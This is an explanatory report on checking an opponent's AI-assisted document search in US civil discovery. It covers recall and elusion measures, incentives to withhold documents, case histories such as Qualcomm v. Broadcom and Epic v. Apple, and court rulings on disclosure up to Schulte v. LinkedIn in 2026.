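# Verifying an Opponent's AI-Assisted Document Search Without Seeing What It Left Out

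## Why a search run by an opponent is hard to check

In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. The side that asks is the requesting party, and the side that searches its documents and hands some over is the producing party. In a large case, the producing party may hold millions of emails and files, and its lawyers now commonly use a machine-learning model to sort them. The requesting party sees only what the search selected, so it has no direct way to tell whether the search left out something it had a right to. Arms-control inspectors face a similar difficulty when a state declares its own weapons, as would anyone checking an AI developer's account of its own computing.

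### The duty to search

In an American lawsuit, a party must produce every responsive document, meaning every document that falls within the other side's request, whether or not it matters much to the case (Oard and Webber, 2013, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*). Other legal systems demand less. In Germany, for example, a party can request only documents it can identify individually. An American party can request documents by category, but it must write the request before seeing any of them. The producing party then interprets the request and carries it out on its opponent's behalf.

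A lawyer can truthfully certify a production that omits many responsive documents, because the certificate covers only the lawyer's effort. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response, which certifies a "reasonable inquiry". According to the official note to the rule, which Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* quotes, the signature means that the lawyer made a reasonable effort to see that the client had provided all the responsive documents available to it. The rule keeps the stronger words "complete and correct" for the disclosures that each side must make without waiting for a request.

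Rule 26(b)(1) also requires discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. A judge weighs the importance of the issues, the amount in controversy, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, point out that the producing party may know better than anyone else what the search will cost and how the documents would change each side's position. It can therefore argue for a smaller search using figures that its opponent cannot check.

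The producing party may lawfully withhold two kinds of document. Non-responsive documents fall outside what the other side requested, and they may contain trade secrets or private correspondence unrelated to the case. Privileged documents, such as a lawyer's advice to the client, may be highly relevant, but the law protects them, and the producing party normally lists them in a log. If it discloses a privileged document by accident, it can usually get the document back. Oard and Webber doubt that this fully undoes the harm, because research on hindsight bias suggests that people who have read a document cannot go back to thinking as they did before. The same concern applies to any checking method that shows the requesting party non-responsive documents.

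In *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022) describe problems with two simpler arrangements. The producing party could hand over everything and let the requesting party's lawyers sort it, but those lawyers might then learn facts they never asked about. Or the requesting party could write a classifier, a program that picks out the responsive documents, and give it to a neutral third party to run. But it would need real documents to train the classifier, and only the producing party has them.

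### How a technology-assisted review runs

Oard and Webber cite research trials in which reviewers averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour. At the faster rate, reading 1,000,000 documents would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for twenty lawyers. Technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, reduces the reading by having people label some of the documents and a model rank or classify the others.

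The producing party's lawyers start with collection, deciding whose mailboxes and which shared drives and databases to copy. Then they usually cull, keeping only certain people's files, certain dates, or documents that contain agreed keywords. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, warn that culling removes relevant documents and that it is hard to quantify how many. They add that lawyers "all too often" check only the review that follows and ignore what the culling removed.

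In the older method, the model learns from a training set and then stops learning. Lawyers create the training set by labeling perhaps several thousand documents as responsive or not. They may choose the documents themselves, or the software may pick those whose classification is least certain. They also label a control set, a separate random sample used only to measure the model. Once further training no longer improves the results on the control set enough to justify the effort, the model scores every remaining document. The lawyers then choose a cutoff score, and the documents below it become the excluded set. A lower cutoff catches more responsive documents but also more non-responsive ones.

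Continuous active learning (CAL), which Grossman and Cormack developed and advocate, has no separate training stage. Reviewers label the documents the model currently ranks highest, the model retrains on those labels, and the cycle repeats until responsive documents become scarce. One stopping rule Grossman and Cormack found effective ends the review when rejected documents outnumber responsive ones by more than 1,000. A review that had found 500 responsive documents would stop after just over 1,500 rejections. Any document the reviewers have not reached by then counts as non-responsive.

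A large language model can replace the trained classifier. In *TAR 1 Reference Model*, Emory, Pickens and Louis (2024) describe a process in which a lawyer writes a prompt explaining what is responsive, and software sends the model the prompt with one document at a time and converts each answer into a label or a score. The lawyer tests the prompt on a control set and rewrites it until the results are good enough. Emory and colleagues want a different person to label the control set, because a prompt writer who had seen those documents could fit the prompt to the test. They also expect problems in setting a cutoff, because a language model may sort documents into only a few grades, whereas a trained classifier scores them on a fine scale. In their illustration, one available cutoff finds half of the responsive documents, and the next finds 98% but also returns three non-responsive documents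 for every responsive one.

Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) reports that generative tools are already in regular use for this work. Peck (2026), who as a magistrate judge wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012, identifies *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, from the summer of 2026, as the first federal decision to accept the use of a generative tool to make the final determination of which documents are responsive.

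After the model selects documents, lawyers may reread them to remove non-responsive ones, and they screen for privilege. In the last step, validation, reviewers label a random sample of documents to estimate recall, the share of responsive documents that the search found. Emory and colleagues mark this step as optional and say that drawing a fresh sample at the end has historically not been standard practice. Many recall figures therefore come from the control set, which the producing party consulted repeatedly while building the model.

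The producing party makes nearly all of these choices. What its opponent learns depends on what the two sides negotiate and on what a court orders, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Step | Who decides | What the requesting party usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Producing party, often after negotiation | The agreed list of people and sources |
| Keyword culling | Producing party, often after negotiation | The keywords, without the documents they removed |
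| Training labels or prompt | Producing party's lawyers | A description of the method; in some cases the training documents |
| Ranking | Software that the producing party or its vendor runs | The name of the product |
| Cutoff or stopping point | Producing party, sometimes bound to an agreed target | The target |
| Human and privilege review | Producing party's lawyers | The documents produced and the privilege log |
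| Validation | Producing party's reviewers | A recall figure; the sampled documents only under an agreement or order |

Law firms disagree about how much the language model changes document review. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) treats it as another tool in a familiar workflow. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* stresses that in earlier TAR a lawyer still judged the documents that the software brought up. This difference matters much less for the excluded documents than for those produced, because under all three methods no person reads most of the excluded ones.

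### Recall and elusion

Two measures describe what a search missed. To illustrate both, consider a collection of 1,000,000 documents. The search selects 100,000 of them, of which 80,000 are responsive. The 900,000 documents it leaves out form the excluded set, which lawyers also call the null set.

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search found. Elusion is the share of the excluded set that is in fact responsive. If *M* responsive documents remain in the excluded set, then

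recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + *M*)

elusion = *M* / 900,000

A requesting party that received all 100,000 selected documents could count the 80,000 for itself. Nobody knows *M* without reading the other 900,000.

If *M* is 20,000, recall is 80% and elusion is 2.2%. If elusion were 5%, which still sounds small, the search would have missed 45,000 relevant documents and recall would be only 64%, because the excluded set is so large that even a low error rate adds up to many documents. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, report that parties commonly settle on a recall of 70% to 80%. In this collection, that range corresponds to an elusion of 3.8% to 2.2%, which is a small difference for a random sample to detect.

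A recall figure also means little without knowing which part of the process it covers. Grossman and Cormack give the example of *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, where the producing party promised a recall of at least 75% and later reported 81%. That number covered only the model's selection. Lawyers then read the selected documents and produced those they judged responsive, and an independent assessment found that they kept about 70% of the responsive documents they read. Multiplying the two rates gives a recall of about 57% for the whole process. Grossman and Cormack say they have no reason to doubt the quality of the production, but they object to accepting it on the basis of the reported figure.

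### What each side stands to gain

In discovery, a lawyer acts as the opponent's agent, under threat of sanctions. Gelbach and Kobayashi argue that whenever a request is at all vague, deciding whether a document falls within it amounts to deciding whether the document is useful to the opponent's case. They call the losses from this arrangement "cross-party agency costs" and expect the lawyer to shirk by sorting with less care, so that the opponent gets fewer relevant documents and more irrelevant ones. Guha and colleagues cite a complaint by families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims, who were suing the gun-maker Remington. The families said that after years of litigation, the company had sent them more than 18,000 random cartoons.

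A lazy opponent would search worse across the board, but a self-interested one has a reason to miss particular documents. In a numerical example from Gelbach and Kobayashi, a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and puts the chance of winning at 50%. Extensive discovery would cost the defendant $30,000 in labour and raise that chance to 75%, which adds $25,000 to the plaintiff's expected award. A defendant who accepted the same odds would therefore lose $55,000 by searching thoroughly. Much of the labour goes on harmless documents, but the $25,000 comes entirely from the documents that shift the odds, and there may be very few of those.

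Recall gives every responsive document the same weight. In the collection of 1,000,000, if a producing party held back the 100 most damaging of its 80,000 responsive documents, recall would fall only from 80% to 79.9%. A good recall figure is therefore fair evidence of a diligent search, but it does little to show that the party handed over the documents it most wanted to withhold.

Judges can, however, sanction a party that hides documents or fails to make a reasonable inquiry, and the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to conceal evidence. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is possible but more limited than one might expect, because deliberate manipulation already carries penalties. They also don't think manual review was better, since lawyers searched opaquely and measured nothing. Yet they observe that sanctions remain rare, "perhaps because there is no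 reliable way to measure" compliance, and if so, the deterrent is weaker than the rules suggest. They add that one model can spread a mistake or a manipulation across millions of documents, with fewer people in a position to notice.

The requesting party also has an incentive to ask for too much, because it writes the request and its opponent pays for the search. In the example above, it would demand $30,000 of work for a $25,000 benefit. It can misuse demands for verification too. Guha and colleagues report complaints from defence lawyers that plaintiffs use calls for transparency about TAR to raise costs and extract confidential information. A requesting party that wins access to a sample of the excluded set will see mostly non-responsive documents, and it may find some of them useful in this dispute or another. The number of non-responsive documents it sees, called the non-responsive disclosure,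 is therefore a drawback to weigh against whatever the check proves.

### Three questions behind one recall figure

To judge whether a search was adequate, a requesting party needs to know whether the collection was complete, the labels were correct, and the model ran as stated. A search can fail on any one of these even if it passes on the other two.

Measurements taken within a collection can't reveal documents that were left out of it. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents includes 100,000 responsive ones, and the producing party finds 80,000 of them. It can truthfully report a recall of 80%. But if keyword culling had already removed another 25,000 responsive documents, recall measured against everything the party held would be 80,000 out of 125,000, or 64%. Failing to copy a mailbox that held responsive documents would also make the reported recall too high. To find such gaps,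 the requesting party needs evidence from outside the collection, such as testimony about who used which accounts.

Wrong labels distort both the search and the check on it. If the lawyers wrongly label a type of document as non-responsive, the model learns to rank that type low, and those documents end up in the excluded set. When the same lawyers label the validation sample, they are likely to reject that type again. Suppose they would reject 15,000 of the 20,000 responsive documents in the excluded set. They would then estimate from the sample that the search missed only 5,000, and report a recall of about 94% when the true figure is 80%. This can happen without bad faith, because competent reviewers often disagree about what is relevant. A second opinion from someone who does not work for the producing party would help, but that person would have to read the documents.

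Checking whether the model ran as stated is the most mechanical of these matters. Someone with the documents, the software, the labels or prompt, and the cutoff could run the process again and compare the results. The requesting party lacks the documents, so it would have to rely on a neutral person or some form of proof. Even a perfect match would show only that the results followed from the inputs, and would not reveal a missing mailbox or a slanted label. A language model makes the comparison harder because it generates words by probability and may give a different answer on a second run. Emory and colleagues note that a model told to answer yes or no will occasionally write something else, perhaps "giraffe", and that the people running the review must decide whether to treat that document as non-responsive or have a person read it.

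## Known cases of withheld documents and how they came to light

In three well-documented American lawsuits, a company withheld documents it was required to give its opponent, and a judge later established what had happened. Two of the companies failed to search the place where the documents were, or refused to open it. The third found the documents and wrongly claimed that they were privileged. None of the judges blamed a machine-learning model.

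### Qualcomm v. Broadcom

In 2005 the chip-maker Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom, saying that Broadcom's products infringed two Qualcomm patents by using the video standard H.264. An industry group called the Joint Video Team wrote the standard and released it in May 2003. Companies that helped write it had to disclose their relevant patents and license them free of charge or on non-discriminatory terms. Qualcomm could therefore win only if it had not taken part in the group in 2002 and early 2003. Qualcomm insisted that it had not, and Broadcom asked for every document about its participation.

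Qualcomm agreed to produce the documents Broadcom requested, but left out more than 46,000 of them, totaling over 300,000 pages. It instead produced 1.2 million pages of marginal relevance, according to Magistrate Judge Barbara Major's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2008). Many of the missing documents directly contradicted Qualcomm's case. Qualcomm had not searched the computers of the two employees it presented as its most knowledgeable witnesses on the subject, and both gave false testimony. Broadcom never asked the court to compel production, because Qualcomm had already promised the documents.

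Broadcom had one piece of contrary evidence, a December 2002 membership list for one of the group's mailing lists. It included the address of a Qualcomm employee, Viji Raveendran. During the trial in January 2007, a Qualcomm lawyer preparing Raveendran to testify searched her laptop for the name of the mailing list and found 21 emails. The legal team decided not to produce them. Four days later another Qualcomm lawyer, who apparently did not know about the emails, told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had sent anything to the list.

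When Raveendran testified, Qualcomm's lawyer asked only whether she had any knowledge of having read emails from the list. Broadcom's lawyer asked whether she had received any, and she admitted that she had. Judge Major wrote that Broadcom had "stumbled into" this testimony. Qualcomm resisted a wider search for weeks after the trial, then agreed to one. By the end of June it had searched the email archives of 21 employees, using obvious terms such as the group's initials, and found the 46,000 documents.

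Judge Major concluded that Qualcomm had intentionally withheld the documents, and she ordered it to pay Broadcom's legal costs of about $8.6 million. The trial judge had already awarded Broadcom its costs on other grounds, and anything Qualcomm paid under that award counted towards the sanction, so the sanction may not have increased the total Qualcomm owed. The trial judge had also ruled that Qualcomm had lost its right to enforce the two patents.

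Judge Major also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers, but the trial judge set that part aside so that they could defend themselves using privileged communications. After fifteen more months of discovery, Major cleared all six of bad faith. In her *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2010), she blamed "an incredible breakdown in communication". One lawyer had asked for the witnesses' own files, but he accepted without checking when Qualcomm's paralegals told him that these would probably duplicate databases they were already searching. The lawyers repeatedly asked whether the company had taken part in the group. By one defence lawyer's count, fifteen Qualcomm employees told them on 31 occasions that it had not, or probably had not. Nobody checked travel records to see who had gone to the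 group's meetings.

Judge Major concluded that the lawyer who signed Qualcomm's responses had made "a reasonable, although flawed, inquiry". She therefore did not sanction him under Rule 26(g), even though the production he certified lacked 46,000 documents.

Judge Major described keyword searches and did not mention a model. A recall estimate based on a sample of the documents Qualcomm had collected would not have helped Broadcom, because the missing emails were in archives that nobody appears to have searched.

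### Brown v. Tellermate

Tellermate dismissed two of its salespeople, Robert and Christine Brown, in August 2011. They sued for age discrimination, and Tellermate replied that they had performed badly. To compare their results with those of younger colleagues, the Browns requested the records that they and other named employees had kept on Salesforce, an online service for tracking sales.

Tellermate's lawyers refused to provide the company's Salesforce data. They told the Browns and the court that Tellermate's contract with Salesforce prohibited it, and that Tellermate could not retrieve historical records anyway. Magistrate Judge Kemp of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio found both statements untrue in his 2014 ruling in *Brown et al v. Tellermate Holdings Ltd. et al*. Any Tellermate employee with a password could log in and look at past records. The lawyers had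 relied on what a few people at the company told them, and there was no evidence that they had ever visited the Salesforce website.

The Browns knew Tellermate could produce the records because they had used Salesforce regularly until the day they lost their jobs. They pointed out that a user could print the information, and Salesforce confirmed this by phone. Christine Brown gave a sworn statement, while Tellermate offered only its lawyers' unverified assertions. In April 2013, Judge Kemp ordered Tellermate to produce the records.

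By then nobody could trust the records in the Browns' Salesforce accounts. Other employees had been able to edit the accounts since 2011, Salesforce kept backups for only three to six months, and Tellermate had not made a copy. When the Browns' lawyer and a forensic expert searched the database, they discovered that Tellermate had renamed both accounts, and Tellermate's own lawyer learned this from them.

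Other gaps emerged after the same order. Tellermate's lawyers had said they were withholding only two documents about an earlier age-discrimination claim, but a list they supplied in May 2013 contained at least thirty more. They had also said Tellermate had produced everything about its sales staff's performance. It then delivered over 50,000 more pages, many of them irrelevant, which it had found by searching for employees' names and nicknames, including "Mike". When the Browns' lawyer asked about the search terms, Tellermate's lawyer replied that this information was arguably privileged.

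Judge Kemp barred Tellermate from using any evidence that it had dismissed the Browns for poor performance, though the district judge could reconsider this. He also ordered the company and its lawyers to pay the Browns' legal fees for the discovery disputes. He barred the evidence because late production could no longer repair the damage, since nobody could tell which records had changed or whom the changes favoured. As in Qualcomm's case, the ruling did not mention any model.

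### Epic v. Apple

In 2021 Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, won an injunction requiring Apple to let app developers direct customers to ways of paying outside its App Store. In January 2024 Apple began to allow such links but charged a 27% commission on the resulting purchases and restricted how the links could look. Epic went back to court.

Testimony at a hearing in May 2024 made the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, suspect that Apple was withholding critical information about how it had chosen this policy. She ordered it to produce every document about the decision. Apple claimed privilege over many of them but later withdrew or lost most of these claims, according to the federal appeals court's December 2025 opinion, which appears in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026).

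*Apple To Appeal Epic's Atty-Client Privilege Challenge Win* (Atkins, 2024) reports that a judge examined a sample of the documents and found Apple's privilege claims too broad, and that Apple and Epic then agreed on a procedure for re-reviewing 57,000 documents. Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld a ruling that the withheld parts of 11 documents were not privileged (MLex, *Apple fails to get documents in Epic Games dispute ruled as privileged*, 2024). Apple reviewed its claims again, and special masters, neutral experts appointed by the court, ruled on documents that it withheld.

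The process was slow. *Epic Slams Apple's 'Deeply Disturbing' Doc Review Delays* (Atkins, 2025) reported that Apple had re-reviewed 21,000 documents by early January 2025, a figure Epic's lawyer called "deeply disturbing". Epic Games' *Objections to Special Master Determinations* (2025) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025) show that both companies were still disputing individual rulings in May.

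Apple argued that it had acted in good faith and blamed Epic, according to the Daily Journal's *Apple fights sanctions over withheld App Store documents* (2025). The judge disagreed. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that she found Apple had withheld ordinary business documents and that its errors all favored withholding. The direction of the errors is a useful test of good faith, because careless reviewers would also have let some privileged documents through. She ordered Apple to pay the full cost of the special masters' review and Epic's legal fees on the issue, according to Cravath, which represents Epic. She also held Apple in contempt for violating the injunction, based partly on documents it had tried to withhold, and the appeals court upheld that finding.

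The two companies had used TAR earlier in the same lawsuit, and Guha and colleagues cite their 2020 dispute about how to validate it. But the privilege claims came four years later, and none of these accounts attributes them to a model.

### Outside evidence and the cases nobody detects

In both Broadcom's case and the Browns', the first sign of missing documents came from outside the opposing company's production. Broadcom had a mailing list from the standards group and a witness's sworn testimony, and the Browns knew the database from their own experience. Testimony also raised the first suspicion in Apple's case, and sampling then confirmed it.

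Sampling worked against Apple because Apple had already identified the documents as responsive and was claiming a legal right to withhold them. The court knew which documents were in dispute, and a judge could read a sample of them. When a requesting party instead suspects that a search wrongly excluded responsive documents, any such documents are scattered among far more irrelevant ones, and the producing party has never acknowledged that they exist.

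These cases show that large companies sometimes withhold important documents, but not how often. A case enters the record only if someone detects the withholding and a judge writes about it. Besides the three known cases, there could be a handful of undetected ones or thousands.

If a company hides a document that left no trace outside its own files, its opponent has nothing to start from, and the case probably never becomes known. Court records may therefore make outside evidence look like a more dependable way to detect withheld documents than it is. None of the three cases involved a model, but this could mean either that abuse of TAR is rare or that nobody notices it.

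### Does technology-assisted review make abuse easier?

Legal scholars have argued about abuse of automated discovery largely without data on how often it occurs. Dana Remus warned in 2014 that lawyers could carry their aggressive and even abusive tactics into the training of a model. In 2020 David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach raised the concern, quoted by Guha and colleagues, that automated discovery "might breed more abuse, and prove less amenable to oversight" than review by people. Engstrom and Gelbach expect lawyers to give up control to technologists, so that discovery disputes become contests between rival experts.

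Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, focuses on who can take part when a case uses technology-assisted review (TAR). Even when a model selects the right documents, it usually provides no explanation that a litigant could follow, so anyone who can't afford an expert has to trust it. Endo gives the example of an employee who sues a multinational company for discrimination. Three supervisors' emails over one year could exceed 100,000 documents, and TAR might be the only affordable way to search them, but the employee would be poorly placed to challenge the results. Most of the early court decisions involved rich companies with their own experts, and Endo wants judges to weigh the loss of participation explicitly when they consider TAR.

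The Tellermate case supports this concern. The Browns could contradict the company's lawyers because they understood the database as well as anyone at the company. They would not have known nearly as much about how a model had ranked documents they had never seen.

Guha, Henderson and Zambrano are less worried, because they think the right review processes can prevent abuse. They find weak points in the training documents and their labels, the handling of several requests at once, the decision about when to stop, and the final measurements. In *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, they add that such manipulation may often be difficult to carry out and that careful supervision can counter it, though they admit that their remedies are "not bulletproof". Qualcomm's case is a reason to take that admission seriously, because the outside lawyers who were supposed to supervise its search relied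 on employees who misled them.

In the short term, Guha and colleagues want the parties' agreements on TAR to include better metrics and disclosures. In the longer term, they propose that a working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, develop benchmark methods for testing these systems. Companies that are often in court already have private benchmarks because they can test software on documents from their earlier cases, which gives them an advantage over occasional litigants. Guha and colleagues prefer these reforms to making the producing party reveal its whole process.

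Their main objection to current metrics is that a single figure for the whole search can hide a failure on one group of documents. Qualcomm's production is an example. On the generous assumption that all 1.2 million pages it produced were responsive, and with 300,000 pages missing, its recall measured in pages would have been 80%, at the top of the range that parties commonly accept. Yet the trial judge noted that Qualcomm had found the Joint Video Team documents from after September 2003, which did not harm its case, but not the earlier ones that damaged it. A separate recall figure for the earlier documents would have been close to zero, but to calculate it, someone would have had to know that the date mattered and include the unsearched archives in the test.

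## What courts have let the requesting party see

When a US judge first approved technology-assisted review (TAR), in 2012, the producing party had agreed to let its opponent see nearly every document its lawyers used to train and test the model. In 2026 another federal judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose even an estimate of how much its search had missed. Requesting parties have obtained most of their access by agreement, and judges have seldom forced an unwilling party to disclose more, though the rulings between 2012 and 2026 did not steadily reduce access.

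### Sharing the training documents

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), five women sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. Its lawyers labeled a random sample of 2,399 and added documents that they picked by judgment or found by keyword, including about 4,000 found with the plaintiffs' keywords. They planned to run seven training rounds of at least 500 documents each, then label another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the model had rejected.

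MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers looked at in these steps, roughly 12,000 in all, many of them irrelevant to the case. Judge Peck had pressed for this at an early hearing, telling MSL that its opponents needed to see the training documents marked non-responsive so that they could object if MSL was "not appropriately training the computer". In his view the lawyers had to reveal how they labeled each document, but not why. He also rejected MSL's plan to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, calling it a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would rank lower.

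The plaintiffs could therefore check MSL's labels themselves, but they had less success in widening the search. They wanted MSL to search the emails of seven male colleagues so they could compare the men's duties with their own. Judge Peck left those mailboxes out of the first phase, partly because the plaintiffs could not explain how they would search them. The plaintiffs still objected to the whole protocol. Their consultant argued that it had no scientifically supported method of validation, so nobody would know whether the search had met an acceptable standard.

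In *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner*, the requesting party, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), labeled the training documents itself. The IRS had asked for everything on two backup tapes. Dynamo called this a fishing expedition and offered predictive coding instead, and the US Tax Court allowed it in 2014. According to eDiscovery Science's *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016), Dynamo drew two random samples of 1,000 documents, one to train the model and one to test it, and the IRS labeled both. When the model performed badly, the IRS labeled another 1,200 documents.

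Dynamo then gave the IRS a table of estimated results at different cutoffs. The IRS chose a recall of 95%, the highest in the table. To reach it, Dynamo handed over 174,091 documents, about 43% of the collection. Dynamo expected 12,705 of them to be responsive, but the IRS found only 5,796 responsive ones. The IRS therefore received more than 168,000 non-responsive documents, although Dynamo had proposed predictive coding to avoid handing over such documents.

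eDiscovery Science suggests that the IRS may have applied a looser standard when it labeled the samples than when it read the production, and concludes that the true recall was probably well below 95%. That does not quite follow, since a stricter standard would also shrink the number of responsive documents left behind. The estimate was shaky for another reason. Every projected number of responsive documents in Dynamo's table is a multiple of 363, which suggests that each responsive document in the test sample stood for 363 in the collection. If so, the 95% column rested on just 35 documents.

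The IRS still suspected that the model had missed something. It considered documents containing certain keywords highly likely to be relevant and asked for all of them. The dispute narrowed to 765 documents that the model had excluded. Dynamo replied that these fell outside the relevant period or were irrelevant for other reasons, according to Mondaq's *Tax Court Finds Predictive Coding Satisfies Reasonable Inquiry Standard*. In 2016 Judge Ronald Buch refused to order Dynamo to produce them. He said the IRS was relying on the myths that human review is the gold standard and that a perfect response is possible.

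eDiscovery Law's *Use of Predictive Coding was "Reasonable Inquiry"* (2016) quotes his conclusion that Dynamo's response "was complete when they produced" the documents the algorithm had selected. Read literally, this would make completeness a matter of following the agreed procedure, and no document that the model missed could count against it. The IRS had given up much of its ground for complaint by labeling the samples and choosing the cutoff.

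### From training documents to results

Judge Peck returned to the subject in 2015, in a dispute between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale. The companies had agreed to disclose the non-privileged documents in their control sets, so he did not have to decide whether a court could make a party reveal its training documents. He thought training documents mattered less in continuous active learning (CAL), where the model keeps learning from new labels throughout the review. He suggested that a requesting party could instead rely on an estimate of recall at the end, look for gaps in the production, and have someone check a sample of documents marked non-responsive. A later protocol in the Broiler Chicken price-fixing litigation made sampling central.

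With these checks, the producing party does not have to reveal how it trained its model. However, if its own reviewers supply the labels, its opponent must still trust them. The *Opinion & Order* in the Rio Tinto case also quotes the Tax Court's 2014 advice to the IRS that a party who believes a response is incomplete "and can support that belief" can file another motion.

In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the requesting party, Hyles, was suing the city for discrimination and asked Judge Peck to make it use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR would probably work better and cost less, but held that he could not impose it. The city had the right to choose its own method as long as that method was reasonable. He added that refusing to use TAR was not yet unreasonable but might become so.

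Judges have not been entirely consistent about what the requesting party may see. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, a challenge to the city's policy of favoring local residents in affordable-housing lotteries, Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker told the city to start using TAR because its manual review was so slow. The plaintiffs later complained that the city's lawyers were marking too many documents non-responsive and so training the model to exclude them. They cited documents the city had released by accident, which they argued it had labeled wrongly.

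In 2017 Judge Parker read the city's account of its training process in private and found the process adequate. She still ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a random sample of non-privileged documents it had marked non-responsive. This was a useful compromise because the judge could examine the method without revealing it to the plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs, who knew their case far better than she did, could check the labels. However, the plaintiffs got the sample partly because the city had made a mistake that helped them.

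The plaintiffs in *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), women who said the fire department's paramedic tests discriminated against them, had no comparable evidence. The city planned to run its model only on emails already selected by keyword. The plaintiffs wanted the city to search the whole collection and give them a part in the process. Magistrate Judge Young Kim sided with the city, which had already described its software, its training method and its plan to test a sample of the rejected documents.

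| Case | What the requesting party could see | How it got this access |
|---|---|---|
| *Da Silva Moore*, 2012 | Training documents and a sample of rejected ones | Agreement, under pressure from the judge |
| *Dynamo Holdings*, 2014–2016 | Samples that it labeled itself; projected results at each cutoff | Agreement |
| *Rio Tinto*, 2015 | Non-privileged control-set documents | Agreement |
| *Hyles*, 2016 | No TAR review to inspect | Judge refused to impose TAR |
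| *Winfield*, 2017 | A random sample of documents marked non-responsive | Contested order, after evidence of errors |
| *Livingston*, 2020 | A description of the method and planned validation | The city volunteered it |

Only the plaintiffs in *Winfield* obtained excluded documents over the producing party's objection.

### Why judges refuse

Judges who refuse access usually rely on one or both of two doctrines. The first is Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. Under it, the party responding to a request is considered best placed to decide how to preserve and produce its own electronic documents. The principle has no legal force, but judges often cite it. According to The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), courts generally defer to a producing party's reasonable choice of method and mostly decline to make an unwilling party use TAR.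 A party can lose this freedom if its process is unreasonable or its production is deficient.

There are practical reasons for Principle 6. A company knows where it keeps its files and what its employees call things, and a judge with hundreds of other cases cannot supervise the training of a model. Courts also do not normally inspect how a law firm's junior lawyers sort paper documents. But knowing where the documents are does not make a company want to find the damaging ones. Even if the company is the most competent party to run the search, it cannot necessarily be trusted to report on it.

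The second doctrine concerns "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side preserved, collected or searched its documents. Courts disfavor such demands because the search is seldom relevant to who should win, and investigating it adds to the cost. In *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 decision from the Northern District of California, the court required the requesting party to show a specific deficiency in the production, not just speculate that one existed.

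Producing parties' third argument is that their training documents are lawyers' work product. US law protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation, and gives the strongest protection to material that reveals what they think about the case. A hand-picked training set might show which facts a lawyer considers important. The argument is weaker for a random sample, because the lawyer does not choose the documents. The requesting party will also learn which of them the lawyer labeled responsive anyway, when it receives those documents.

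In the Biomet hip-implant litigation in 2013, Judge Robert Miller refused to make the manufacturer identify the documents it had used to train its search software. His decision did not depend on treating them as work product. The plaintiffs were already entitled to the responsive documents in that set, but he found nothing in the discovery rules that entitled them to learn how Biomet had used those documents. He still criticized Biomet for refusing to cooperate without explaining why.

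A prompt for a language model is closer to a lawyer's private thoughts because it is written in words. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) explains that courts are applying their usual tests, such as whether someone prepared the material for litigation and whether it reflects a party's or lawyer's thinking. Judges in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X* protected prompts that litigants had written for their own use, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). A prompt for sorting documents may deserve less protection, because much of it probably restates the opponent's request, although successive drafts could show what the lawyer was trying to include or leave out.

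### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The 2026 dispute over LinkedIn's search involved both deference to the producing party and the rule against discovery on discovery. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid Premium service are suing the company, claiming that it monopolized the market for professional networking and overcharged them. In May 2026 LinkedIn told them it would search the files of 19 employees, first by applying 25 search strings, or combinations of keywords. It would then use Relativity aiR, a product built on a large language model, to identify the responsive documents among those that matched.

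The subscribers asked for more information and LinkedIn gave some. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that LinkedIn used no training set, and that people would check samples from each category aiR sorted documents into. aiR compares each document's text with written criteria and produces a recommendation with cited passages and a reason. The keyword search left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

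The subscribers then asked the court to forbid the keyword culling, which they said "artificially reduce[s]" the number of documents that aiR examines. They also asked that aiR be run on all the files of all 19 employees, and they requested figures on how well the review worked, including estimates of elusion, the document error rate, and the number of people checking aiR's decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on June 30, 2026.

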